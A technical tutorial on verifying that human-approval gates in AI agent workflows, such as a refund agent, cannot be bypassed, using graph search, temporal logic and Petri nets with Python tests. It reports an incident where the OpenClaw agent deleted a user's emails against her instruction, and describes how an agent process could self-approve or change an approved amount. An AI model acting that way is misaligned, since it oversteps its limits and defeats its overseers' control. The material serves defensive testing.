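# Testing that a human-approval step cannot be bypassed

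## What an approval gate is and the two ways it fails

An approval gate is a step where an automated process stops until a person approves or rejects its next action. Organisations put these gates before payments, software deployments, deletions and publications because these actions have effects outside the system and are hard to undo. An action that may run only after a person has approved it is called a guarded action.

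Business software has had approval steps for decades, but who holds the power to act has changed. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the older arrangement using the example of merging code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review software. The person who approved the merge usually also held the login session that carried it out. With an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools to perform them, the agent process may hold the login session while a person reviews the change somewhere else. The merge can then go ahead even if that person has not approved it.

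*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how such systems work, lists three common patterns for human intervention. The agent pauses for explicit confirmation before every potentially consequential action, acts and has a person inspect the results before it continues, or runs alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask. Inspecting the results is not an approval gate if the action has already had its effect outside the system. People who see too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore makes the gate the last of three stages, in which fixed rules block some actions outright, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. A tester has to know which actions are left to the person before testing the gate.

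### A refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The program has six steps, named start, draft, check, review, pay and end. In the start step, it reads the customer's message. In the draft step, a language model writes a proposal, which is an exact description of one guarded action, including its target and all its parameters. In this example, the proposal is a refund of €240.00 for order 5120. In the check step, ordinary code compares the proposal with the order and the shop's refund rules. The review step is the approval gate, where a member of staff sees the proposal and approves or rejects it. If they approve it, the program goes to the pay step and then to the end step. If they reject it, the program returns to the draft step and the model tries again.

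The executor is the component that carries out the guarded action. In the shop, it is the code in the pay step that calls the payment provider. The steps pass information to each other through shared state, which is data that several steps of a run can read and change. The shop's shared state holds the order number, the amount and a field called "approved", which the review step sets to true when the member of staff clicks the button.

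Some gates let the reviewer change an action as well as approve or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain, a software library for building agents, lets the person edit the parameters before approving. If the reviewer lowers the refund to €200.00 and then approves it, the approval covers €200.00 and no longer the amount the model proposed.

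### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting her mail. Yue wrote, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

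Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which agent software replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can keep working. She said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost as a result. Even if that isn't the full explanation, the weakness existed before the inbox grew, because her instruction was only text for the model to read, and the commands that deleted mail could run whether or not the model followed it. With a gate, the program itself blocks the action until an approval arrives, whatever the model writes.

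Forgetting happens in more than one product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped. Better memory should make such accidents rarer, but a model can still occasionally fail to follow an instruction.

### The path claim and the record claim

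When the shop's manager says that no refund goes out without approval, the manager is making two claims that need different tests. The path claim is that no run reaches the pay step without an approval at the review step. The record claim is that the refund the pay step executes is the one the person approved.

The path claim is easiest to state with a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). In a workflow graph, the nodes are the steps of a program and the edges are the permitted moves between them. The refund agent's graph has six edges: start to draft, draft to check, check to review, review to pay, review back to draft, and pay to end. Node B is reachable from node A if following the arrows from A can lead to B. Pay is reachable from start, as it should be, and every route uses the edge from review to pay, which a run may take only on approval.

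Now suppose that the payment provider sometimes times out, crashing runs that the reviewer has already approved. To spare the reviewer a second look, a developer adds an edge from check straight to pay for runs that resume after an error. The edge is meant for approved runs, but a run that crashed at draft, before anyone reviewed it, also takes it when it resumes. Its route is start, draft, check, pay. A route that shows how a property fails is called a witness path.

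The same shortcut produces a less obvious failure. The reviewer rejects a refund, and the run returns to draft and crashes there. When it resumes, it goes from check to pay despite the rejection. A test that checks only for review somewhere on the route would pass this run, even though the path claim requires the reviewer's approval.

The record claim can fail even when a run takes the right route. Suppose the reviewer approves €240.00 for order 5120. Before pay runs, the agent process handles a late message from the customer, revises its draft and writes 2,400.00 into the amount field. Pay reads the shared state, finds "approved" set to true and the amount set to 2,400.00, and sends €2,400.00. Inspecting the graph would not reveal the problem, because the run used only permitted edges and a person did approve. The shop's rules did not catch the change either, because check ran when the amount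 was still €240.00.

Programmers know this as the gap between time of check and time of use. A program tests a condition at one moment and relies on the result later, and the thing it tested can change in between. When a person does the checking, the gap may last minutes or days. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security company's specification for high-risk AI actions, describes both forms of the problem. An approval may cover an earlier version of the action, or the action may change after the decision. The specification places the deciding check at the "execution boundary", the last point at which the system can refuse the action before it has an outside effect.

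Two tools from cryptography let the executor detect the change. The first is a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 256 bits, always the same bits for the same text and in practice different bits for any other text. Even a small change to a proposal, such as from €240.00 to €2,400.00, therefore changes its digest. A digest alone is weak protection because anyone can compute one, and a process that can overwrite the amount may also be able to overwrite the stored digest.

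A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer computes it from the data with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. If the approval carries a signature over the digest, the agent process can still change the amount and compute a new digest, but it cannot sign the new digest in the approver's name. A signature does not close the gap in time, so the executor still has to make the comparison itself immediately before it pays, and then pay the amount it compared.

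Each claim can hold while the other fails, and the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues treats them separately. It sets four conditions that must hold before an action runs. One concerns the route the run took, and another requires the digest of the thing about to be acted on to match the digest in the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that a log line reading "Alice approved" would satisfy neither of these two conditions, because it does not identify what she approved or which run her approval covers.

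### Why the usual test establishes neither claim

Most teams already have an end-to-end test of the gate, which runs the whole program as a user would. It submits a refund request, waits for the review screen, clicks "approve" and confirms that the payment succeeded. This test is useful because it shows that the gate can let an approved request through and that the steps work together.

The test cannot establish the path claim, because that claim covers every possible run and the test performs only one. The run goes start, draft, check, review, pay, end, and it would take the same route with the developer's shortcut in place, since nothing crashes during the test. Repeating the test does not help much, because rejection leads back to draft, and this loop allows an unlimited number of different runs. If the test checks for the payment only at the end, it would also pass on a system that sent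 the money before the click. A second test that clicks "reject" and confirms that no payment follows is worth having, but it also covers only one route.

The test doesn't verify the record claim either. Nothing changes the shared state between the click and the payment, so an executor that compares the amount with the approval behaves the same as one that pays whatever amount it finds. Asserting that the payment was €240.00 doesn't help, because both executors pay €240.00. To tell them apart, the test has to change the amount after the approval and check whether the executor refuses to pay.

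Yue's case fits this pattern. She wrote that the instruction had been working well on her "toy inbox", but those successes didn't show whether it would still work in a run long enough to trigger compaction.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that errors which open unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use", because normal use does not usually include attempts to take such paths. They called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement. One example cannot show that such a requirement is met, because every way in which unauthorised use might happen has to be accounted for. They recommended inspection, down to reading the software line by line, but said this is practical only if the protecting mechanism is small and simple.

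### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Both claims come from work on shared computers in the early 1970s, when users with different security clearances had begun to run programs on the same machine. Anderson (1972) based the recommendations in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, on the reference monitor, which he traced to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. A reference monitor checks that the user has permission whenever a running program tries to use data, devices or other programs. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to test, "exhaustively if necessary".

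In the refund system, the natural place for such a mechanism is directly in front of the executor's call to the payment provider. The requirement that the system always invoke it corresponds to the path claim. Anderson applied this requirement to the operating system as well as to users' programs, so in the shop it covers the repair script and the overnight batch job as well as the agent. The requirement of tamper resistance relates to the record claim, since a record that the agent process can rewrite can't prove what the person approved. Keeping the mechanism small means putting the check in one component, where a tester can read all of it, instead of spreading it over six steps.

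Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle of complete mediation, under which a system must check every access to every object for authority. They wrote that it covers initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it applies to the developer's shortcut in the shop, which was a recovery route. They also advised being sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The "approved" field is such a remembered result, because it records that somebody once said yes and stays true when the amount changes.

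Complete mediation is a property of the whole system, so no check inside the executor can guarantee it. If a second program can call the payment provider directly, money can still leave without approval, even if the executor checks every record perfectly. Wu and colleagues say of their own specification that a valid record does not show that every route to the action passes the check. Whether every route does so depends on how the organisation has deployed the system, including whether it uses credential confinement, in which only the executor holds the key or token that the action needs.

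### Trust assumptions

Whoever designs the tests has to decide which parts of the system may misbehave. Three belong on that list for the refund agent.

The developer is honest but makes mistakes. The shortcut from check to pay was a reasonable idea with a badly specified condition, and a colleague reviewing the change might well have accepted it. Tests of the path claim exist mainly to catch mistakes like this.

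The model's output may be wrong for no visible reason, or because text in a customer's message steered it. So nothing the model writes can count as evidence of approval, not even a statement that the reviewer has agreed.

The agent process, meaning the running program around the model, can write shared state, so it can change the amount and set "approved" to true without going through review. If the program opens the edge from review to pay whenever that field is true, the agent process can in effect approve its own refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly do not trust the agent process, or the ordinary code that coordinates the steps, to authorise an action. Under their design, an attacker who controls either of these can prevent payments but cannot forge an approval or bypass the check, as long as credentials are confined.

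Some components have to be trusted. In the shop, these are the executor with its check, the service that records and signs approvals, the keys, and the screen on which the reviewer reads the proposal. An attacker who controls one of them can defeat the record claim without touching the agent. For example, if the screen displays €240.00 while the service signs €2,400.00, the signature is still valid. Neither claim covers the reviewer's judgement, so both hold even when a person carelessly approves a fraudulent refund.

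## Testing that every path to the action passes a valid approval

The refund agent can run in an unlimited number of ways, but its workflow graph has only six nodes and six edges. A search of that graph can check every route without running the agent or calling a model.

Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to connect such steps, check a graph when they build it, but these checks cover other mistakes. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 135 faulty workflows from public bug reports on six frameworks, all of which passed their own framework's built-in validation. Teams therefore have to add the approval test themselves.

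### Deleting the gate and searching for the action

The test takes four steps:

1. List the guarded actions and find every node that carries one out. In the refund agent this is only pay.
2. Delete the gate nodes, here only review, together with all edges into and out of them.
3. Search from start along the remaining edges.
4. If the search reaches a guarded node, fail and print the route as a witness path.

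In Python the search fits into ten lines:

```python
def find_bypass(graph, start, guarded, gates):
    routes, queue = {start: [start]}, [start]
    for node in queue:                      # the queue grows during the loop
        if node in guarded:
            return routes[node]
        for nxt in graph[node]:
            if nxt not in gates and nxt not in routes:
                routes[nxt] = routes[node] + [nxt]
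                queue.append(nxt)
    return None

GRAPH = {"start": ["draft"], "draft": ["check"], "check": ["review"],
         "review": ["pay", "draft"], "pay": ["end"], "end": []}

def test_every_refund_passes_review():
    path = find_bypass(GRAPH, "start", {"pay"}, {"review"})
    assert path is None, path
```

The function skips the gates, which has the same effect as deleting them. On the correct graph, it visits start, draft and check, reaches no other nodes and returns None, so the test passes.

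The developer's shortcut for resumed runs (bug A) adds pay to the steps that may follow check. The test then fails and prints start, draft, check, pay. A shop that added review to an older program but forgot to remove the old edge from check to pay would have the same fault. Chen and colleagues found a similar one in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, where a step had both a router, which picks the next step, and an unconditional edge to somewhere else, and the program followed both.

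A short proof shows that the test gives the right answer for any graph. If a route from start to pay avoids review, deleting review leaves that route intact, so the search, which visits everything it can reach, still arrives at pay. Conversely, any route the search finds also exists in the original graph and avoids review, so it is a real bypass. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to justify an optional check in its tool for testing agent workflows.

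Loops cause no difficulty, because a run that goes round the rejection loop ten times can reach only the nodes it could reach by going round once. The validator that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe accepts only graphs without loops, so its users must first unroll every retry loop to a fixed length.

The search looks at each node and each edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to |V| + |E|, the number of nodes plus the number of edges. The version above also spends time copying routes, which a slightly longer program avoids by storing only each node's predecessor. Xavier and colleagues ran all their structural checks on a generated graph of 5,000 nodes in about 105 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a team to run the test on every code change.

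### One gate and several gates

The test checks for a property known in graph theory as dominance. *2-Vertex Connectivity in Directed Graphs* (2014) defines a node u as dominating a node w if every path from the start node to w contains u. With a single gate, the test passes exactly when the gate dominates the guarded action. In the correct refund graph, start, draft, check and review all dominate pay. With bug A, only start, draft and check do. Known algorithms find the dominators of every node in linear time, which is useful for a program with dozens of guarded actions. The list of pay's dominators is also worth printing for whoever reviews a change, since it contains every step that no refund can skip.

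When there are several gates, it's possible that none of them dominates pay on its own. If the shop sends refunds up to €500 to a shift lead and larger ones to the finance team, each refund goes through only one of the two gates. Together the gates form a cut, a set of nodes whose removal leaves no path from start to pay. The function above tests for a cut if the caller passes both names in `gates`.

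A cut doesn't show that the right person approved. If a routing mistake sends a €2,400 refund to the shift lead, every route still crosses one of the two gates and the test passes. Finding this mistake takes a separate search for each class of refund. For large refunds, the tester keeps only the edges that a refund over €500 can take, deletes only the finance gate and looks for a route to the pay step. Bindschaedler and colleagues also ask for dominance where one gate is enough and for a branch-specific cut where different branches need different kinds of gate.

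If the shop requires both people to approve, every path to pay must go through both gates. The test must then delete the gates one at a time, because deleting both at once would miss a path that goes through only one of them.

### Deleting only the approved edge

The path claim requires an approval, but deleting the node only tests whether every path visits the reviewer. The test therefore misses Bug B, where a refund goes to pay after the reviewer rejects it. After review, a short piece of code chooses the next step from the reviewer's answer. "Reject" leads to draft, and every other answer leads to pay. This works until somebody adds a third button, "reject and close". The new answer doesn't match "reject", so the code sends the refund to pay.

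Deleting review does not reveal bug B, because the faulty route runs through review. The tester has to leave the node in place and delete only the edge that a run takes on approval. The easiest way to do this with the existing function is to put an extra node in the middle of that edge:

```python
GRAPH["review"] = ["approved", "draft", "pay"]    # "pay" is the default branch
GRAPH["approved"] = ["pay"]
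path = find_bypass(GRAPH, "start", {"pay"}, {"approved"})
```

The search now returns start, draft, check, review, pay. It also finds every bypass that deleting the node would find, because a route that never visits review cannot use an edge that leaves review. A bridge is an edge that lies on every path from the start to some node. *2-Edge Connectivity in Directed Graphs* (2014) describes linear-time methods for finding all bridges once the dominators are known.

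This test needs a graph that represents each branch as a separate edge. Xavier and colleagues define an edge as a pair of nodes, so the approved branch and the default branch from review to pay become one edge, and deleting it hides the bug. Chen and colleagues label each branch. One of their rules flags any router with two differently labelled branches to the same step, which would catch bug B even if nobody had recorded which branch means approval. The rule also produces some false alarms. It would flag a review screen with the buttons "approve" and "approve with changes", and in their evaluation the tool still flagged about one in five of the corrected workflows in this category of fault.

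Other work on agents also distinguishes whether a step ran from what its outcome was. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that a shop's agent may read an order only after a customer lookup has succeeded and returned the owner of that order. *PrefixGuard* (2026) records calls and accepted calls separately. In one of its retail examples, two runs both called the exchange tool and passed the benchmark's check on calls, but the shop's system accepted the exchange in only one.

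### Tracking whether the approval is still valid

Bug C passes both deletion tests because every route still goes through review and uses the approved edge. A developer adds a step called adjust between the approval and pay, to refund the customer's return postage as well. The reviewer approves €240.00, adjust changes the amount field to 246.90, and pay sends that amount. Chen and colleagues found a similar fault in OpenAIWorkshop, a public project built on Microsoft's Agent Framework, where the workflow returned its final refinement without sending it to the reviewer.

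For the refund agent, an approval must come before the payment, with no write to the proposal in between. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, part of a catalogue of common rules for the order of events, treats this as a separate case, in which one event must follow another and no event of a certain kind may fall between them.

To test this, the search has to track whether the run holds a valid approval. It can do this with a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain events happen. The approval automaton has two states, "none" and "valid", and starts in "none". An approval moves it to "valid". Writing to the proposal or leaving review without approval moves it back to "none". All other events leave the state unchanged. A run breaks the rule if it reaches pay while the automaton is in "none".

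The search then runs over pairs, each made up of a node and a state of the automaton. With adjust the graph has seven nodes, so there are at most 14 pairs. A few lines build the graph of pairs, and the function from before can search it:

```python
def add_approval_state(edges, clears):
    pairs = {}
    for a, label, b in edges:               # from, branch label, to
        for valid in (False, True):
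            after = label == "approved" or (valid and a not in clears)
            pairs.setdefault((a, valid), []).append((b, after))
            pairs.setdefault((b, after), [])
    return pairs

pairs = add_approval_state(EDGES, {"draft", "review", "adjust"})
path = find_bypass(pairs, ("start", False), {("pay", False)}, set())
```

For bug C, the witness path, with the state on arrival at each step in brackets, is start (none), draft (none), check (none), review (none), adjust (valid), pay (none). The run gains a valid approval after review and loses it after adjust. Moving adjust before check fixes the program because the reviewer then sees the final amount. With this change, the search reaches pay only in the state "valid".

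There are at most twice as many pairs as nodes and twice as many moves as edges, so the search still takes linear time. In general, there are at most |V| · |Q| pairs, where |Q| is the number of states in the automaton, and a run can usually reach only some of these pairs. *PrefixGuard* combined the automaton of one task with a monitor that keeps four yes-or-no flags, and a complete search found 19 reachable pairs.

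With only two states, the test can also avoid searching over pairs. It can delete the approved edge and call `find_bypass` once from start and once from every reachable step that clears the approval. This is enough because a run that arrives at pay without a valid approval has no approval on its route after the last step that cleared it, or after start if no step did. For bug C, the call from adjust returns the route adjust, pay. The search over pairs is better when the rule needs more states, for instance because two people must approve the same version.

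The result depends on a correct list of the steps that write to the proposal, and the graph's shape alone doesn't show which steps those are. Chen and colleagues' tool found 50% of the 135 faulty workflows using only rules about shape, and 84% when it could also use labels describing what the steps do, such as how shared data combines several writes. Some writes are easy to overlook. For example, a step that changes one field but writes back the whole shared state has also written the amount.

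The pay step can also go on the list of clearing steps. The test then fails if an edge sends a failed payment back to that step for a retry, because the retry would rely on an approval that the first attempt had already used. The test cannot detect writes from outside the graph, such as the change that followed the customer's late message, and only a check in the executor can stop them.

### Approval before the action, or after it

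"No deployment without an earlier approval" is a precedence rule. When translating a policy into a formal rule, it is easy to confuse this with a response rule, such as "Every deployment is followed by an approval", because both mention a deployment and an approval in a fixed order. A program can satisfy the response rule by deploying first and getting approval afterwards. *SPECS Patterns*, a set of notes on such rules, describes a response property as "like a converse" of a precedence property.

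Engineers often write these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. `G p` means p holds at every step, and `F p` means p holds now or at some later step. `p W q`, read "p weak until q", means p holds until q happens, or forever if q never happens.

Xavier and colleagues list 'tool:deploy -> F tool:approve' among their example policies, under the name "Deploy approval". This is a response rule, which requires an approval at some point after a deployment. Their tool turns it into an automaton with the states idle, waiting and violated. A deployment moves the automaton from idle to waiting. From waiting, an approval moves it back to idle and another deployment moves it to violated. A workflow that goes from start to build to deploy to end, with no approval step, passes because the automaton is still in waiting when the run ends, and the tool reports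 nothing.

The table compares that rule with the precedence rule `!deploy W approve`, in which the exclamation mark means "not".

| Events, in order | `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve` | `!deploy W approve` |
|---|---|---|
| deploy | passes | fails |
| deploy, approve | passes | fails |
| approve, deploy | passes | passes |
| approve, deploy, deploy | fails | passes |

The published rule requires an approval between any two deployments, but not before the first. The same tool has an optional gate check, which deletes the human steps and searches what remains. This check correctly fails a workflow with no approval step. The rule language has no operators for the past, but it has an "until" form, and events can carry tags when the tool watches a live run. If every event except a deployment carries the tag `not_deploy`, the rule `not_deploy U tool:approve` reports any deployment that comes before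 the first approval.

Under the precedence rule, no deployment happens before an approval. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives the same form, `!P W S`, for "S precedes P". The matching automaton has three states, closed, open and violated, and starts in closed. An approval moves it from closed to open, and a deployment while it is closed moves it to violated.

The "until" in this rule has to be weak. The ordinary operator, `U`, also requires the approval to arrive eventually, so a run in which the reviewer rejects the refund and nobody pays it would count as a failure. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak form for an agent that books business trips. The agent must not book until it has checked the distance, and if it never checks, it must never book. A separate rule requires the trip to be booked eventually.

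The last row of the table shows a weakness in the precedence rule as well. Once the automaton is open it stays open, so a single approval on Monday morning permits every deployment that follows. Part of the remedy is to apply the rule to each proposal separately. Anand and colleagues do this for routes, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The other part is to close the gate again whenever the proposal changes. Specification Patterns has a form for "after Q until R", which for the refund agent becomes:

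`G((write & !approve) -> (!pay W approve))`

After any write to the proposal, no payment may occur until there is a new approval. Combined with `!pay W approve`, which covers the beginning of the run, this rule expresses the behavior of the two-state approval automaton as a formula.

A rule that looks back from the payment is shorter. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules that can use the operators ONCE (something happened earlier) and SINCE (a condition has held ever since something happened). With `S` for SINCE, the refund rule is `G(pay -> (!write S approve))`, which means that at every payment there has been an approval and no write since. `ONCE approve` alone would miss bug C. Agents broke rules of this kind in simulated customer service with five language models, where the paper's guard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338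 changes that the customer had not confirmed.

### Tests that pass for empty reasons

`find_bypass` returns None whenever it fails to reach the action, even if the gate isn't the reason. The search will never find `pay` if a developer has renamed it to `issue_refund`, or if the graph under test has lost an edge and no route leads to `pay`. Running the search once with nothing deleted, and requiring it to reach every guarded node, catches both problems.

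The list of guarded actions may be incomplete. If the agent gains a tool that issues vouchers and nobody adds it to the list, the test still passes while vouchers go out without approval. If the list instead names the harmless tools and the test treats every other tool as guarded, a new tool fails the test until somebody classifies it as harmless or puts it behind the gate. This works only if every step declares which tools it calls, and Xavier and colleagues include a check for tool steps that declare none.

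`find_bypass` correctly fails when the gate list is empty, because it deletes nothing. A test that loops over the gates and checks that each one dominates `pay` would pass, because the loop never runs. The default human-gate check in *Agentproof* is even weaker. It only tests whether the graph contains a human step somewhere, so the refund graph with bug A passes. A gate list that is too long also hides faults. If somebody adds `check` to the list by mistake, the search can't enter `check` and misses the route of bug A.

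The test also depends on how finely the graph divides the program. If a single function asks for approval and then pays, its node belongs on both lists, so the search can never enter it. The developer has to split the function into two steps for the test to be meaningful.

A few assertions cover most of these cases:

```python
assert GUARDED and GATES and not GUARDED & GATES
for action in GUARDED:
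    assert find_bypass(GRAPH, "start", {action}, set()), action
```

### Seeding faults to see the test fail

These assertions show that the search had something to find, but not that it would find a bypass. To check that it would, the tester puts a known fault into a copy of the graph and requires the test to fail. The three bugs are a good starting set. The test must also pass on the correct graph, because a test that always failed would detect every fault too. Chen and colleagues' collection likewise pairs each faulty workflow with the maintainers' correction.

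| Graph | Delete review | Delete the approved edge | Search with approval state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | passes |
| A: edge from check to pay | fails | fails | fails |
| B: default branch from review to pay | passes | fails | fails |
| C: adjust after the approval | passes | passes | fails |

A script can also generate faults by adding an edge to pay from every other node in turn. In the six-node graph, edges from start, draft and check must make both deletion tests fail. A second, unapproved edge from review must make the edge test fail. An edge from end to pay does not bypass the gate, because a run that has reached end has already been through an approval. It does allow a second payment, however. The script should also check that the printed witness path includes the edge it added, since a test can fail for the wrong reason.

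Seeded faults show only that the test catches the kinds of fault somebody thought of. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their validator judged all 999 of their generated graphs correctly, but they say this result does not measure resistance to bypasses in real use.

### False alarms from impossible branches

The search follows every edge in the graph, whatever condition the program attaches to it. Suppose the developer fixes the shortcut so that a resumed run goes from check to pay only if the system holds a valid approval for that refund. The graph still has the edge of bug A, so the test still fails, even though no refund can now skip the approval. Xavier and colleagues accept such false alarms so that their search misses no route through the graph. They did not measure how often the alarms occur.

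Believing that a branch is impossible is not a good reason to silence the alarm, because the developer of the original shortcut also believed that only approved runs would take it. Changing the graph is usually better. Resumed runs can go to review, where the program looks for a stored approval and, if it finds a valid one, takes the approved branch without asking the reviewer again. Every route to pay then uses the approved edge, and the check for a valid approval is in one place, where ordinary unit tests can try it with a missing approval or one for a different amount.

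Some false alarms arise because two branches depend on the same fact. If the program checks at two points whether the refund is over €500, the graph contains routes where the answer is yes the first time and no the second. Adding the answer to the pairs in the search removes those routes and at most doubles the number of pairs. But this is correct only if nothing changes the amount between the two checks, and a step like adjust changes it.

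If an exception is unavoidable, it should cover a single edge. *Agentproof* lets users exclude whole nodes from its findings, but excluding the `check` node could hide a future bad edge from `check` to `pay` along with the harmless one.

### Joins that wait for all inputs

Parallel steps can also raise false alarms. The shop might add a fraud scan that runs while the reviewer reads the proposal, and make pay wait for both. In the graph, check leads to review and scan, which both lead to pay. With review deleted, the search still finds the path start, draft, check, scan, pay. No run can complete that path without the reviewer, because pay waits for the review. The search reports it anyway because it counts a node as reached once any predecessor is reached, even if the node is a join, a step that must wait for all its predecessors.

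Petri nets can express the waiting. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent the steps. A transition can fire only when each of its input places holds a token, and firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. In the shop's net, check puts one token in review's input place and one in scan's. An approval and a finished scan each put a token in a separate input place of pay, so pay can fire only after both. If the tester deletes the transition for approval, one of pay's input places stays empty and pay can never fire. The test therefore checks whether the net without that transition can reach any marking, or distribution of tokens, in which pay can fire.

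Researchers who study business processes use a special kind of Petri net called a workflow net. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) defines it as a Petri net with one place where a case starts, one where it ends, and everything else on a path between the two. The net is sound if every case can finish without leaving tokens behind and every transition can fire in some run. The second condition rules out a test that passes only because pay is unreachable.

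An exact answer can take much longer than a graph search. If k steps run in parallel and each is either waiting or finished, they have 2^k combinations, which is more than a million for 20 steps. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which applies workflow nets to the software that runs agents, points out that once a net has reset arcs, which empty a place in one move, no general algorithm can decide whether it is sound. A designer might well use a reset arc to cancel an approval. If no place can ever hold more than one token, the net has finitely many markings, so a complete search is still possible.

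A faster test ignores the fact that firing removes tokens. It marks the starting place as fillable, then marks the output places of any transition whose input places are all fillable, repeating this until nothing changes. Real runs lose tokens that this calculation keeps, so if the calculation never enables pay, no real run can either. The test takes linear time and avoids the false alarm about the fraud scan. It can still raise a false alarm where the program chooses one of two branches and a later join waits for both, since a real run would wait at that join forever.

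All of this assumes that the running program waits at the join. In SurfSense, a project built on the LangGraph framework, Chen and colleagues found a step that ran twice because two ordinary edges led into it and no barrier made it wait for both. They detect this fault by checking for parallel branches of different lengths. If the refund agent had the same fault and the branch through review were one step longer, pay would run as soon as the scan finished, before the reviewer had decided, and again after the approval, so the alarm would be correct. Before treating pay as a join, a tester should therefore run a case in which the scan finishes first and confirm that pay waits for the review.

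## Making sure the tested graph is the graph that runs

The tests so far search a dictionary called `GRAPH` that somebody wrote by hand. If the dictionary leaves out a move the refund agent can make, the search won't find that move, and the test can pass even though the program pays without approval. An extractor is a program that builds the graph automatically, either from the agent's source code or from the objects its framework creates. But extractors make mistakes too, and the test still only proves something about the graph it searches.

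Xavier and colleagues call an extraction correct if it meets three conditions: every node corresponds to a step of the program, every step appears as a node, and the graph has an edge between two nodes exactly when the program permits that move. For an approval test, a missing node or edge is the dangerous error because it can hide a bypass. An invented edge mostly causes false alarms, but it can also make the search with nothing deleted succeed when the program has no working route to `pay`.

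The approval test also needs labels, which the three conditions don't cover. These labels mark which nodes are gates, which nodes carry out guarded actions and which branch means approval. If the extractor labels an ordinary node as a gate, the search skips that node and misses every bypass that runs through it.

### Destinations chosen while the program runs

LangGraph offers three ways to move from one node to the next. A normal edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function that picks the next node. A node can also return a `Command` object whose `goto` field names the node to run next. LangChain's *Graph API* guide tells developers to annotate such a node with its possible destinations, because LangGraph uses the annotation to decide which edges to draw. Developers can also pass a list called `destinations` when they add the node. According to LangChain's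 *add_node*, this list affects only how the graph is drawn, not how it runs.

Suppose the check step lists review as its only destination, and a developer later adds a line that returns `Command(goto="pay")` for refunds under €10. The only edge leaving check in the extracted graph still goes to review, so the test passes, and these small refunds go out without approval.

Such a gap can go unnoticed because the program runs normally. In *ToolNode returns Command.goto cause wrong graph in studio*, a thread on LangChain's forum, FlyingCarlos described an agent whose coordinator hands work to a planner through a tool. The agent worked, but its drawn graph looked wrong. The suggested fix was to declare the planner as a destination.

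A team can enforce the declared destinations itself by wrapping each node in code that stops the run if the node returns any other destination. The undeclared jump to the `pay` node then causes an error the first time a small refund arrives.

LangChain also warns that a normal edge still runs when a `Command` is added to the same node. If the review node keeps an old edge to the pay node and a developer adds a `Command` that sends rejected refunds to the draft node, a rejected refund goes to both draft and pay. The test that deletes only the approved edge finds this fault, provided the extractor doesn't label the old edge as the approved one.

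Conditional edges can cause the opposite error. LangChain's *add_conditional_edges* explains that if the routing function has neither a type hint nor a mapping from its return values to node names, the drawn graph has an edge to every node. If such a branch follows check, the extracted graph contains an edge from check to pay, and the test fails even though the program may never take that edge. Declaring the real targets in the type hint or mapping fixes this.

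A routing function can also return `Send` objects, which run a node once for each item in a list. Each run gets its input from its `Send` object instead of the shared state. A batch step could start five refunds this way, each with an amount it wrote itself. The extractor has to add the edge from the batch step to the pay node, and the tester has to count the batch step as one that writes to the proposal.

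### Nested graphs

A node can contain a whole graph. If the shop moves draft, check, review and pay into a nested graph called refund, the outer graph shrinks to start, refund and end. The gate and the guarded action are now both inside the refund node, so a search of the outer graph can't show whether any route between them is safe. The extractor has to replace the refund node with the steps inside it.

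Two features of LangGraph make this harder. An inner node can use `Command` to jump to a node of the outer graph, so the expanded graph needs those edges too. Code inside a node can also call a nested graph as a function, and an extractor that reads only the outer graph's nodes and edges won't find the nested graph. Adding the nested graph as a node makes it visible to the extractor.

### Saved runs that resume on a new graph

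Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the permitted moves during a run. Xavier and colleagues point out that an earlier test result may no longer hold after such a change. They propose either testing the changed graph again or forbidding changes.

A similar problem arises when a team deploys a new version while old runs are unfinished. LangGraph saves the state of a run and resumes it on whatever graph the team has compiled since. Suppose the shop's new version moves the check from before the review to after it, making the normal route start, draft, review, check, pay. The old and new graphs both pass every test described so far. But a run that crashed at check in the old version resumes at check in the new one and goes on to pay without a review.

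To catch this, the tester first searches the old graph for every pair of node and approval state that a saved run could be in, and then searches the new graph from each of those pairs:

```python
def assert_safe_starts(pairs, starts):
    for pair in starts:
        path = find_bypass(pairs, pair, {("pay", False)}, set())
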